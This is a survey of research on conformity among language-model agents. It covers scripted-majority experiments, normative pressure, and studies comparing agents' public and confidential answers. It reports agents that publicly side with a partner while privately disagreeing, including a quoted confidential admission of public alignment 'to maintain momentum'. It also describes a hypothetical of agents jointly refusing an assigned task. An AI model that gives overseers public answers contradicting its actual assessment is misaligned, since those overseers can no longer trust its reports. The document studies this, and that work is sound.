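# Conformity and coordinated refusal in groups of language-model agents

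## What it means for an agent to agree, go along or refuse

A language-model agent conforms when it changes its answer towards the answer of the other agents in its group, though it would have kept its own had it worked alone. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model instructions and a context (the text the model can read), often adds tools such as a search engine, and feeds the results back in until the task ends. Developers put several agents on one problem so that they can debate answers, plan and criticise each other's work, on the assumption that the agents will catch each other's errors. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test that assumption. If the agents merely repeat one another, the votes of ten agents may carry little more information than the vote of one.

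Researchers study conformity by asking an agent the same question in front of its peers and again in private, and the two answers can differ. A related question is whether agents that can read each other's messages have ever jointly refused a task. Much of the vocabulary for both topics comes from experiments on people in the 1950s.

### How a group of agents works

The members of a group are often copies of a single model with different contexts. Each agent has its own instructions, and perhaps a name and a persona. It sees another agent's words only if the program copies them into its context. A shared transcript or message board is text that the program copies to every agent. Each agent speaks once per round, and the program may count votes after the last round.

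Huang and colleagues built a chatroom of this kind, in which ten agents discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. The program reshuffles the speaking order every round, and each agent can read the previous five rounds and any earlier messages in the current one. In some runs, one or three of the ten are attackers told to argue for a particular false answer. The rest receive ordinary discussion personas and no warning. Before the first round and after every later one, the program asks each ordinary agent the question in a separate call, and the answer never enters the chat. Another model then labels the private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and labels the public message by whether it endorses the false claim, rejects it, hedges, ignores it or is unrelated to it.

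*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller arrangement. Two agents hold roles in an institution, for instance as academics who must decide whether to submit a manuscript, and in some conditions one of them would lose something by disagreeing openly. At every turn the program collects four outputs in a fixed order: a survey response and a free statement off the record, then a survey response and a free statement in public. The program adds only the public statement to the history that both agents read.

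In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) study conformity without any discussion between agents. They prompt a model to imagine a meeting of 20 people who must choose a fruit to display in a room. They tell it that its "current private preference" is apple, that two colleagues it asked both said banana, and that everyone will see its vote. The other 19 participants exist only in the prompt, and the experimenters assign the model's starting view instead of measuring it. This lets them change one sentence, so that the ballot becomes anonymous, and attribute any shift in the votes to that sentence. A live discussion is closer to the systems that people deploy, but it is much harder to tell which message moved which agent because every agent is reacting to every other.

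### Three senses of "private"

The agents in these experiments carry over only what the program puts back into their context, and the program leaves out their confidential answers. An agent cannot reread in round six what it told the experimenter in round five. The model generates each private answer afresh, from roughly the same transcript as its public answer but with a different final instruction. When a private answer matches the solo answer (the one the agent gave before it saw anything from its peers), the model has reached the same answer again despite the discussion, and need not have been holding it back the way a person who stays quiet in a meeting can hold back a reservation.

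The easiest way to look behind an agent's public answer is to ask it a confidential question. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the response as a second observable output, produced under a different description of the audience, rather than as privileged access to a belief or an intention. The response still has an audience, which is whoever asks the question. The word "confidential" is also part of the prompt, so it may elicit the sort of text that people write when someone promises them confidentiality.

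A second candidate is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. Peers usually do not see it. It requires no extra question, and it can directly influence the answer that follows. But it is still text that the model generates, and it may leave out whatever actually determined the answer.

The third is the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes its context. Bito and colleagues record them just before the model starts writing its vote, once with the sentence that makes the ballot public and once without it, and subtract one set from the other. They do the same for a sentence saying that the model's colleagues have seen the room and know its lighting. If the two differences point in different directions, the two kinds of pressure may work differently inside the model, even when the vote is the same. This measurement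 involves no audience, but someone has to show that a given pattern of numbers stands for "apple", or for avoiding conflict, before it can count as evidence of either.

### Asch's experiments on people

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, designed the experiment that most of this research imitates. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full account. A newcomer sat in a classroom with a group of other male students, usually seven to nine, who were working for Asch. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines on one card was the same length as a line on another. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, Asch's helpers all named the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches longer or shorter than the correct one. The newcomer sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. Asch told his helpers to answer clearly, not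 to argue, and not to look surprised when the newcomer disagreed.

The 123 newcomers erred on 36.8% of the critical comparisons. A control group of 37 students, who wrote their answers without knowing anyone else's, erred on 0.7%. The newcomers varied widely, with 29 never erring and six erring on all twelve critical comparisons. When the majority gave the right answer, there were only three errors in 738 judgements. Asch stressed that most answers stayed independent of the majority, and that the lines influenced answers more than the group did.

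Many accounts give Asch's error rate as 32% rather than 36.8%. The lower figure comes from an earlier chapter, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951), which summarized "first findings" from 50 subjects, with 68% of answers on critical trials correct. A footnote in the 1956 monograph mentions a "preliminary abstract" of the same studies, apparently this chapter. If the 50 subjects are among the monograph's 123, the other 73 must have erred on about 40% of the critical trials. That is plausible, since the rates at Asch's three colleges were 33.4%, 43.0% and 39.3%, and did not differ significantly. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) puts the 95% confidence interval around Asch's early error rate at plus or minus ten percentage points. So 32% and 36.8% are estimates of the same effect, the second from a larger sample.

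The effect has lasted, though its size varies. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. Bond and Smith gathered 133 such studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries that place more weight on the group than on the individual. There is therefore no single human rate to compare with a model's.

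### Why people go along, and how far

A wrong answer in Asch's experiments could have several causes. In interviews afterwards, some of those who had gone along with the majority said that they knew the right answer but did not want to stand out. Others had concluded that the majority must be seeing something they had missed, and a few seemed not to have noticed any conflict. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 paper on how social psychologists retell their classic findings, similarly argues that people given such an artificial task may be honestly unsure as well as afraid of disapproval.

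The standard names for these two routes come from Deutsch and Gerard (1955). Informational influence is taking other people's answers as evidence about the world, and normative influence is conforming to meet their expectations, for instance to win favour or escape ridicule. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would weaken when nobody could tell whose judgement was whose. Bito and colleagues base their measure on that prediction, counting the extra conformity under a named ballot, compared with an anonymous one, as normative. In *Group Size and Conformity*, a review with a meta-analysis of 125 Asch-type studies, Bond likewise argues that normative influence is probably stronger when people answer publicly and face the majority. For a model, "normative" here describes a sensitivity to sentences about being observed, which does not establish that anything in the model wants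 approval.

A separate distinction is between compliance and private acceptance. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* defines compliance as conforming in behaviour alone; in private acceptance, the person's belief changes too. In 1958 the psychologist Herbert Kelman drew a similar distinction between compliance to gain a reward or avoid a punishment and the "internalization" of a view that fits one's own values. Normative pressure tends to go with compliance, and informational influence with acceptance, but not always. Someone who fears ridicule may persuade himself that the group is right, and someone who finds the group's evidence persuasive may be too proud to admit it.

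The economist Timur Kuran's term preference falsification covers a narrower case, in which a person misstates what he wants because of the social pressure he perceives. The term applies only if there is a real want behind the statement, and a model's confidential answer does not by itself establish that there is one. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it in public and believe that the others support it. To find it, a researcher must measure each member's estimate of what the others privately think, in addition to what the studies above require.

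### Four patterns in an invented group

Suppose five agents, A to E, must decide whether to install a software update tonight or wait for another test. When asked separately, B answers "install" and the other four answer "wait". B then argues for installing in a shared transcript, the agents vote publicly, and each agent afterwards answers again in private. B chose "install" before the discussion, so its vote for "install" cannot be conformity. The other four agents each show a different pattern.

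| Pattern | Solo answer | Public answer | Later private answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | wait | wait | wait | A |
| Complied | wait | install | wait | C |
| Persuaded | wait | install | install | D |
| Switched silently | wait | wait | install | E |

The public vote and the private count are both three to two for installing, but two of the five agents gave private answers that contradicted their votes. They did so in opposite directions, which left the totals the same, so finding the mismatch requires comparing each agent's vote with its own private answer.

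If D and E in the example also complied, as C did, the group would vote four to one for installing, although four of the five privately answer "wait". If each of those four, when asked, also predicted that the others privately favour installing, the result would have the form of pluralistic ignorance.

In real transcripts, an agent may also hedge or change the subject. Such an agent has not gone along in public, and its later private answer shows whether it held its original answer or switched silently. Huang and colleagues draw a finer distinction between a "silent knower", which keeps the true answer in private and ignores the false claim in the chat, and an agent with a "hidden infection", which gives the false answer in private but only hedges on the claim or ignores it in the chat.

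Timing can also produce a spurious silent switch. An agent that speaks early in a round may say "wait", read four arguments for installing, and then answer "install" to the confidential question, even though its public answer matched its private one when it spoke. Huang and colleagues therefore check their results on the agents that spoke last in a round, since those agents had no further arguments to read.

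A changed answer does not prove conformity on its own. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may answer "wait" on one attempt and "install" on the next with no peers involved. Without a baseline, researchers may mistake this randomness for persuasion. Asch compared his results with those of 37 students who answered alone, and Huang and colleagues run the same ten-agent discussion without an attacker.

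### Refusing work

Refusal concerns an agent's tasks rather than its answers, which the table covers. An agent refuses when it declines a task that its instructions assign and that it could carry out, either in words or by leaving the work undone. In a parallel refusal, several agents refuse the same work, each for reasons it would have had alone. In a coordinated refusal, several agents refuse because of what they communicated to each other, and would not all have refused alone.

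Suppose someone now orders the five agents to install the update and delete the records of the failed tests, and all five post that they will not do it. If they are copies of one model, and that model also refuses the order when it works alone, the refusal is parallel, even if the thread looks like a joint decision. If only A would have refused alone, and the other four refused because of A's message, the refusal is coordinated. The distinction depends on what each agent would have done without the thread. Conformity can also play a part, since C might refuse in front of the others but delete the records when it receives the same order separately.

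## Experiments with scripted majorities

The usual way to measure conformity in a language model is based on Asch's experiments. The model first answers a question alone, then answers it again after being shown several other participants' answers, which are all the same wrong one. Only one model is running. The experimenter scripts the other participants' answers in advance, so they never react to what the model writes.

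Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, chose scripted peers because live ones would make their own errors and influence each other, so no two models would face the same majority. They argue that scripting makes little difference to the model, since it cannot tell a live peer's "C" from a scripted one.

In their version, seven peers each give a letter without an argument, as in "Participant 1: C", and the model must also reply with only a letter. The experimenters keep only the questions that the model got right alone. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the majority's wrong answer. Questions on which it switches to a different wrong answer stay in the total but do not count as conformity. The model gives its two answers in separate contexts, so it never sees its earlier one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) leave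 the earlier answer in view. Whether the model can see that answer can change the rate severalfold.

### How often models give in

Soffer and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all well behind the current frontier. The nine tasks cover factual knowledge, logical deduction and a text version of Asch's line task, in which the lines are rows of equals signs. The average conformity rate was 13.3%. Among the six models that solved at least 70% of the items alone, it was 10.4%, which Soffer and colleagues compare with the 32% reported in Asch's 1951 chapter. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed on 40.8% of its trials. Without it, the average is about 11%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

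Similar designs have produced much higher rates. Ni and Zou asked four models to complete facts that take two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and then had three scripted peers assert a wrong answer. The share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the eleven models that conformed on at most 16.9% of trials in Soffer and colleagues' tests, and it did not respond to any form of pressure in Bito and colleagues' fruit vote. A conformity rate therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt. Ni and Zou used fewer peers, had them repeat a whole sentence instead of a letter, and asked different questions. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which accounts for the gap.

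Adding more peers does not always increase conformity. A single peer asserting a wrong answer moved at most 10% of Ni and Zou's agents. Gemma gave in to three peers in 25% of cases but to five in only 8%. The content of the peers' claim also matters. When the peers placed the church in Italy and concluded that the answer was Rome, 49% of Qwen3.6-27B's agents gave in, compared with only 6% when the peers conceded the right country but named a wrong capital. Ni and Zou call these comparisons exploratory and give no confidence intervals for them.

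Models conform more on tasks they find hard. For each model, Soffer and colleagues ranked the nine tasks by how hard the other eleven models found them, and this ranking predicted which tasks the model conformed on most (an average rank correlation of 0.48). Large models rarely conformed at high rates. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, only two of 36 model-task pairs had a conformity rate above 20%. Soffer and colleagues attribute this to large models solving more of the tasks, although neither size nor average accuracy significantly predicted a model's overall conformity rate when it answered without reasoning.

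*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by showing models a majority's answers after their own first response. Soffer and colleagues summarize the result as conformity rising as accuracy fell across the 57 subjects of a standard exam-style benchmark (a correlation of −0.78), and also as the model's confidence in its first answer dropped. Informational influence would produce this pattern, since other people's answers are more useful to someone who is unsure. Part of the pattern may also come from including only questions the model first answered correctly. A model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and these lucky guesses, which are more common on hard tasks, enter the experiment as correct answers that the majority could overturn.

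Asking the models to reason before answering halved the average conformity rate, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Adding one peer who gave the right answer did not help on average. The rate went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference well within chance, whereas Soffer and colleagues cite a fall from 32% to 5.5% when Asch did the same in his experiments. With this ally, the four largest models conformed slightly less, and five of the twelve models conformed more. The small and medium-sized models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the correct peers nearly outnumbered the others.

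### Labels on the peers

Soffer and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model which group it belonged to, and put a group label beside each peer's answer. One pair of groups, Group Blue and Group Green, was meaningless. Another separated AI assistants from human participants, and a third separated the model's own family from GPT models. The peers' wrong answers were the same throughout. Without labels, the rate was 13.3%.

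| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

On average, the models followed their own group on 16.7% of trials and the other group on 7.6%. The gap was largest for the colours, which carry no information about who is likely to be right. Humans were the only outsiders whom the models did not follow significantly less often than unlabelled peers. The paper suggests that training may have taught models to defer to people, or that models may assume unlabelled participants are human anyway. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which the paper cites, people also conformed more to their own group than to the other, but the gap was far larger (58% against 8%).

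When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, one correct peer from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. The paper reports that reasoning removes most of these effects, because conformity to either group's majority then does not differ significantly, on average, from conformity to an unlabelled one. But the label still has some influence with reasoning, since in the appendix's direct comparison of the two majorities, conformity is 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other (p = 0.001, uncorrected for multiple tests).

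Labels that claim credibility have a stronger effect. When the prompt called both the model and the wrong majority "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", without any supporting evidence, conformity averaged 23.5%. It reached 35.8% when the one correct peer lacked the credential. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, likewise found that a label such as "experts" mattered more than the size of the group. They note that a model in such an experiment faces no social penalty for disagreeing, so they interpret the effect as a learned habit of treating expert opinion as strong evidence or of complying with cues to defer.

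### Who sees whom, and how much an agent weighs its own view

In the experiments described so far, the model sees every peer at once, but an agent in a deployed system may see only some of the others. Han, Tan and colleagues studied this in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using seven live agents that judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In some groups, the agents sent their judgements to a single hub, either directly or through intermediaries. In others, the agents formed a ring in which each saw two to five neighbours, or a complete network in which each saw all six others.

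Each agent gives a judgement *y* (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. The program then combines an agent's own judgement with those of its neighbours:

score = [α · p(own) · y(own) + (1 − α) · Σ p(neighbour) · y(neighbour)] / [α · p(own) + (1 − α) · Σ p(neighbour)]

The agent's new judgement is "false" if the score is at least 0.5. The experimenters choose the weight α, so it does not measure how stubborn the model is. The score depends only on the other agents' views at α = 0 and only on the agent's own view at α = 1.

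Setting α, the weight on an agent's own view, to 0.75 usually gave the most accurate results. With GPT-4o in every position, a hub that heard directly from the six other agents was right on 69% of claims at α = 0, 82% at 0.75 and 77% at 1. The formula adds up the neighbours' weights, so they can together outweigh an agent's own view even at 0.75, which Han and colleagues call "self-reliant". If all seven agents are equally confident, the hub's own view gets 0.75 parts out of 2.25, or a third of the total weight. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, the same setting gives an agent's own view 60%. Changing the shape of the network at a fixed α therefore also changes how much weight an agent gives its neighbours, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

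Denser networks agreed sooner. At α = 0.75, GPT-4o agents needed 5.1 rounds to become unanimous with two neighbours and 3.4 with six. Han and colleagues warn that dense connections also raise the risk of a cascade in which the group settles confidently on a wrong answer. But for all three models they tested, average accuracy at this weight was higher with six neighbours than with two (85% against 79% for GPT-4o). These differences are small, and Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors are below nine percentage points. Groups reached unanimity fastest at α = 1, even though the formula cannot change any agent's judgement at that weight. Something else must have changed the agents' judgements, perhaps the new judgement that each one writes every round. The results show that the connections within a group affect how quickly it agrees, but they are weak evidence about how readily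 a model conforms.

### Evidence for normative conformity

Following the group can be a sensible way to find the right answer to a question. Bito et al. test whether models also go along without that reason, using a choice between apples and bananas in which neither option is right. They swap the model's assigned fruit with its colleagues' to cancel out any general preference for one fruit, run each condition 120 times, and count the votes for the colleagues' fruit.

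The basic comparison is between a secret ballot and a named one. When four colleagues disagreed with the model being tested, four of the six models voted with the colleagues more often if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B did not. The experimenters then kept the ballot named and told the model either that its vote would count in its performance review or that it would not. Conformity was higher in five models when the vote counted, and GPT-5.1 now responded strongly. The paper bases its claim that up to five of the six models show normative conformity on this result. In another comparison, the colleagues were either regular teammates or temporary collaborators whom the model would not work with again. Regular teammates raised conformity in four models. Llama-3.1-70B's conformity could not rise because it already voted with its colleagues every time.

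In the test of informational conformity, models were told either that their colleagues had seen the room or that they had not. Five models conformed more when told that the colleagues had seen it.

The colleagues have the same opinions and the same knowledge of the room whether or not the ballot is named, so their advice is equally good evidence in both versions. The extra conformity under a named ballot must therefore come from something other than trying to choose the best fruit. The comparison of teammates with temporary collaborators is harder to interpret, because a model might reasonably trust the judgement of people it has worked with before.

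A simpler reading is that the models follow cues in the prompt. For example, phrases like "performance review" might push a model towards agreement whatever the rest of the sentence means. Bito and colleagues' design does not rule this out. They could have tested it by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, or by stating that the review rewards independent votes. If conformity still rose in the second case, the models would be reacting to the phrase and not to its meaning. The design also lacks a prompt that doesn't describe the ballot, so the difference might come from the promise of secrecy lowering conformity as well as from publicity raising it.

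A more sophisticated version of this reading is harder to rule out. The training text of a language model contains many accounts of people in meetings, and a model asked to play a participant may simply imitate those people. It would then respond to the meaning of each sentence, and so pass the tests just described, without having any approval to gain or conflict to avoid. The assigned preference is also only a line in the prompt, and the vote shows whether that line or the colleagues' lines had more influence. Because the preference is described there as "private", the wording may even suggest to the model that its vote could differ. More scenarios of this kind would not settle the question, because every social pressure in them reaches the model as a sentence.

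Asking the models why they conform would not settle the question either. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that when GPT-4 attributes its conformity to "Bayesian reasoning", it is probably reproducing the language of scientific texts rather than reporting why it conformed.

Bito and colleagues also examined activations in Llama-3.1-70B. The sentence about the named ballot and the sentence about seeing the room shifted the activations in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers, and the shifts became similar only in the last five. Bito and colleagues suggest that this may indicate two separate mechanisms. But any two different sentences in different parts of the prompt might shift the early layers differently, and the paper has no comparison with sentences unrelated to conformity.

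The experiment does support the claim that several models are more likely to vote with their colleagues when the prompt makes the vote public or consequential. Even this evidence is limited, because the printed prompts all concern the same choice of fruit, and five of the six models ran with almost no randomness, so 120 runs of one prompt are close to one run repeated.

### Taking away the speaker

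A scripted majority puts both a group of participants and several copies of a wrong answer in the context. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two. They tested six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After a model had answered, they inserted a block of text and asked again. The wrong answer they inserted was the one the model had ranked highest among the wrong options. They then counted how many initially correct answers changed to any wrong answer.

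| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six lines of the form "Person 1: The answer is B." | 57.4% |
| Six lines of the form "The answer is B." | 66.5% |
| Six named peers speaking conversationally | 66.8% |
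| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The bare statement, which the paper calls the no-source condition, flipped about two-thirds of the correct answers even though it mentioned no peers. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the rate by nine points, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it by thirteen. Rewording each line made almost no difference (65.9%). The experimenters also tested two models with the answer options hidden, so that the model had to write its answer out. Bare statements still flipped 75.4% of answers, and the expert panel added only about two points.

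The effect does not depend on repetition. In a separate test on two models, a single bare statement flipped 91.6% of answers, and six identical ones flipped 74.7%. One named speaker flipped 51.3%, and six different speakers flipped 62.7%. Even when a model had assigned more than 99% probability to the right answer, bare statements flipped between 52% and 70% of its answers. Initial confidence predicted which answers would change only slightly better than chance. This link is much weaker than the one Zhu and colleagues found between uncertainty and conformity, perhaps because a bare statement affects confident and uncertain answers alike.

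One objection is that a model may read an unattributed "The answer is B" as coming from the person who asked the question or from an answer key, either of which would carry more authority than "Person 1". Hu and Qu reply that the same wrong answer still flipped 67.7% of answers when it appeared in a corrupted log file, where nobody seems to be speaking. They argue that it mattered more whether the text looked like evidence. In another test on two models, the rate was 52.0% when the prompt described the lines as an unrelated random string and 91.5% when it attributed them to a person. They conclude that most of the effect is informational rather than normative.

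The paper calls the no-source rate a floor, with any social effect added on top of it. This does not quite fit the results, because the rate fell below that floor when the lines were attributed to people. The control shows that an unattributed wrong answer is enough to change these models' answers, but not that peers influence them through the same mechanism, since two different causes can each be sufficient to change an answer.

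Neither Soffer and colleagues nor Ni and Zou include a control in which the wrong answer appears without a speaker, so nobody knows how much of the 13.3% and 90% rates reported earlier depends on the presence of peers. Comparisons that change only the description of the group are more reliable. The wrong answer is the same in both conditions, so its text cannot explain the gap between blue and green majorities or the gap between named and secret ballots.

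### Persuaded or only going along

All of these experiments measure whether the model changes its answer after seeing the group. In the earlier software-update example, agents C and D both switch to "install" in public, and only their later private answers show that D was persuaded and C was not. An experiment that used a scripted majority and collected only one answer afterwards would record the same result for both agents.

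The models in Hu and Qu's experiment that switched to a wrong answer gave it an average probability of 92%, but this doesn't show that they were persuaded. The figure measures how likely a model was to give that answer in that context, and an agent that was merely going along could give it just as high a probability. In one of Ni and Zou's conditions, a coordinator told the agents which claim to state regardless of what they believed. They complied almost every time, so anyone reading only their statements would have counted nearly all of them as persuaded.

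## Experiments that compare public and confidential answers

To separate persuasion from compliance, Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' off-the-record study collects both a public and a confidential answer from the same agent at every turn. The researchers use the same role and transcript for both calls, then add only the public answer to the transcript.

In each run, two copies of one model spend five rounds on a decision with no objectively correct answer. They decide whether to submit a manuscript with some incomplete validation, whether to promote a candidate whose record is strong but short, or whether a coalition of environmental groups should endorse a climate bill that leaves enforcement undefined. Their roles favor opposite choices. In the manuscript case, an early-career scientist worries about rival groups publishing first, while a senior coauthor wants the experiments finished. Each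 answer begins with one of two fixed labels, such as "submit now" or "delay submission", which makes it easy to check whether the public and confidential answers match.

The experimenters put pressure on one of the two agents by adding a few sentences of background. Some described a past favour. In the promotion case, for example, the leader sponsoring the candidate had once rescued the agent's own promotion. Others described future dependence. For instance, the senior coauthor, who is known to dislike rushed papers, will lead the younger scientist's tenure committee. Two comparison conditions gave the agent more reasons to keep to its role's position. In one of them, the scientist had delayed a paper the year before and another group had published first. A fifth condition added no background. No prompt told the agents to agree, persuade or win. The experimenters ran each combination of ten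 models, three decisions and five conditions five times, for a total of 750 runs.

### The gap under pressure

With no added background, the targeted agent's public and confidential labels differed in 2.8% of turns. They differed in 39.9% of turns under pressure and in 0.5% when the background supported the agent's role. While the targeted agent was under pressure, its partner, which was not, gave different labels in 0.6% of turns. A separate model also compared the public and confidential texts with the labels removed, and the share it classed as contradictory rose from 2.1% to 19.4%.

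A Substack essay by cbbsherpa, in *Folding Toward the Future?*, correctly reports the study's figures of about 97% agreement without pressure and a split of roughly 40% under pressure. The essay also claims that expected dependence influenced the models more than past favours did, but the paper's results, averaged across the ten models, only partly support this.

| Background added | Public answer sides with partner | Confidential answer sides with partner | The two differ |
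|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Past favour | 44% | 13% | 46% |
| Future dependence | 53% | 23% | 34% |

Future dependence produced more public agreement than a past favour but a smaller gap between public and confidential answers, because it changed the confidential answers too. More agents behaved like D in the software-update example, which changed both answers, and fewer like C, which changed only its vote. The gap measures only compliance, so a small gap does not mean that an agent resisted. Under future dependence, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and confidential answers never differed, but both sided with its partner in a third of turns. Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed in only 9% of turns, but it sided with its partner in 36% of its public answers and 27% of its confidential ones.

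Results varied widely by model, and few models were close to the 40% average. After a past favour, public and confidential answers split in 92% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85% for Grok 4 and 83% for GLM-5, but in 13% for GPT-OSS-120B and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

In one run on the promotion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first opposed the candidate both publicly and confidentially. Its public answer changed to "promote" in the second round and stayed that way, but its confidential answer was "do not promote" in every round. By the last round it wrote in confidence that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". Other runs look much less like a hidden reservation. When GPT-OSS-120B discussed the manuscript, it reversed its public and confidential answers together twice before they differed in the final round.

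### How much of a gap is noise

An agent's public and confidential answers can differ by chance, even when the audience has no effect. Suppose an agent answers "wait" 80% of the time and "install" 20% of the time, whoever is reading. In two separate calls, it answers "wait" and then "install" in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, and the reverse in another 16%, so its answers differ in 32% of pairs. In general, the rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of two possible answers. The rate peaks at 50%, when both answers are equally likely.

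A gap between public and confidential answers is therefore evidence that pressure changed the answers only if it exceeds the gap without pressure. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues make this point about their survey, in which agents rated statements on a five-point scale. Even with no added background, 35.8% of the paired ratings differed, so much of the 53.9% under pressure is ordinary variation. Answers chosen from fixed labels vary far less. An agent that gave its usual answer about 98.6% of the time would produce the 2.8% of pairs that differed.

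Subtracting the baseline does not remove all the noise, because pressure could also make an agent's answers less consistent. If an agent under pressure sided with its partner 28% of the time both in public and in confidence, and each answer was independent of the other, the two would differ in 40% of turns. This matches the observed figure, even though the audience would have had no effect.

The direction of the splits is evidence against this explanation. Random splits should run both ways equally often, but the paper's figures imply that the agents sided with their partner only in public in about 35% of turns, and only in confidence in about 4.5%. Noise also cannot explain the highest split rates, because it cannot produce splits in more than 50% of turns. This reasoning works less well for some individual models. MiniMax M2.7 split in 25% of turns after a past favour, but in most of those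 turns only the confidential answer sided with the partner, so it would be a mistake to count them as public compliance.

A more direct check would be to ask the public question twice under the same pressure and compare the two answers. This would measure the noise in public answers under that pressure.

The paper's standard error of 1.3 percentage points is also too small. It is calculated as if all 1,500 answers under pressure were independent, but each conversation supplied five of them, and together they cover only three decisions. The overall effect is large enough that a bigger standard error would not cast doubt on it, but the study provides little evidence of how big the gap would be for a fourth decision.

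### Twenty agents with assigned beliefs

A group of two agents has no majority for its members to misjudge. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) looked for pluralistic ignorance in groups of 20, using 100 scenarios about norms such as a return to the office or a neighbourhood ban on gas-powered leaf blowers. In each group, 16 agents were given a "private belief" against the norm and four were given one in favour of it. The opponents' prompt also described signs that most people supported the norm and gave them the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in."

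The program first asks every agent for its honest view and promises that nobody else can see the response. Two rounds of discussion follow, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. The share of opponents that conformed in public averaged 85% across eight models, ranging from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7.

"Conformed" is a loose category here because neutral statements counted as conformity. A program scored each statement by looking for words such as "oppose" and "concerns" or "support" and "makes sense". An agent could raise the conformity rate by asking a question or changing the subject, without endorsing anything. YS checked the scores against human judgements for GPT-4o-mini and found 82% agreement. The conformity rate was 70% by human judgement and 58% by keywords. The check covered only one model and sorted every case into conforming or dissenting, so it does not show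 how many agents endorsed the norm and how many avoided taking a position on it.

The authority behind a norm made little difference to conformity, which was highest, at 88%, when a few people had mentioned the norm casually. If the agents were weighing the consequences of speaking out, an order from a chief executive should have silenced more of them than a casual mention.

Pluralistic ignorance also requires the agents to misjudge each other. After the discussion, YS asked the opponents in three models to estimate what percentage of the group privately opposed the norm. The true figure was 80%, and the average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. Only 15% of the GPT-4o-mini agents thought that opponents were a minority, compared with 58% of the GPT-4o agents. Most GPT-4o-mini agents therefore recognized that opponents were not a minority, so those of them that conformed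 do not fit the definition of pluralistic ignorance. The paper's figures for Kimi-K2.7 contradict each other, because it reports an average estimate of 42% but also that only 0.1% of agents gave an estimate below 50%.

### When one agent dissents openly

Pluralistic ignorance among people can be fragile, because people who learn that others share their doubts have less reason to hide them. YS tests this by inserting a message from an open dissenter after the second round. The dissenter says it has serious concerns about the policy and asks, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" Two more rounds follow, with ten speakers in each. A rise of more than 30 percentage points in the share of open opposition counts as a cascade.

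Cascades followed in 16% of scenarios on average. Kimi-K2.7 had none in 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had six and Qwen3 235B had 26. GPT-4o was an outlier with 48, and its conformity fell from 87% to 58% after the message. The average would be 35% if a cascade required a rise of only ten points, and 5% if it required a rise of more than fifty. The rates may be unstable, since GPT-4o-mini had cascades in 14% of scenarios in the main results but in only 3% in the comparison with human judgements.

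YS then strengthened the message for four of the models. When the dissenter claimed to have spoken privately with several people who shared its concerns, the cascade rate rose from 48% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. When it instead reported an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy, the rates were only 25% and 36%. These lower rates are surprising if agents hold back because they misjudge the group's views, since the poll directly corrects that mistake. YS suggests that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. Another possibility is that they did not believe the poll, which came from a single speaker and contradicted everything else in the transcript. None of the three messages moved Kimi-K2.7.

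The paper concludes that simulated societies may look more stable than real ones. The experiment has no matched human groups, so the paper compares the simulations with historical cases such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, which are famous because a cascade happened.

### Acting skill or dissent

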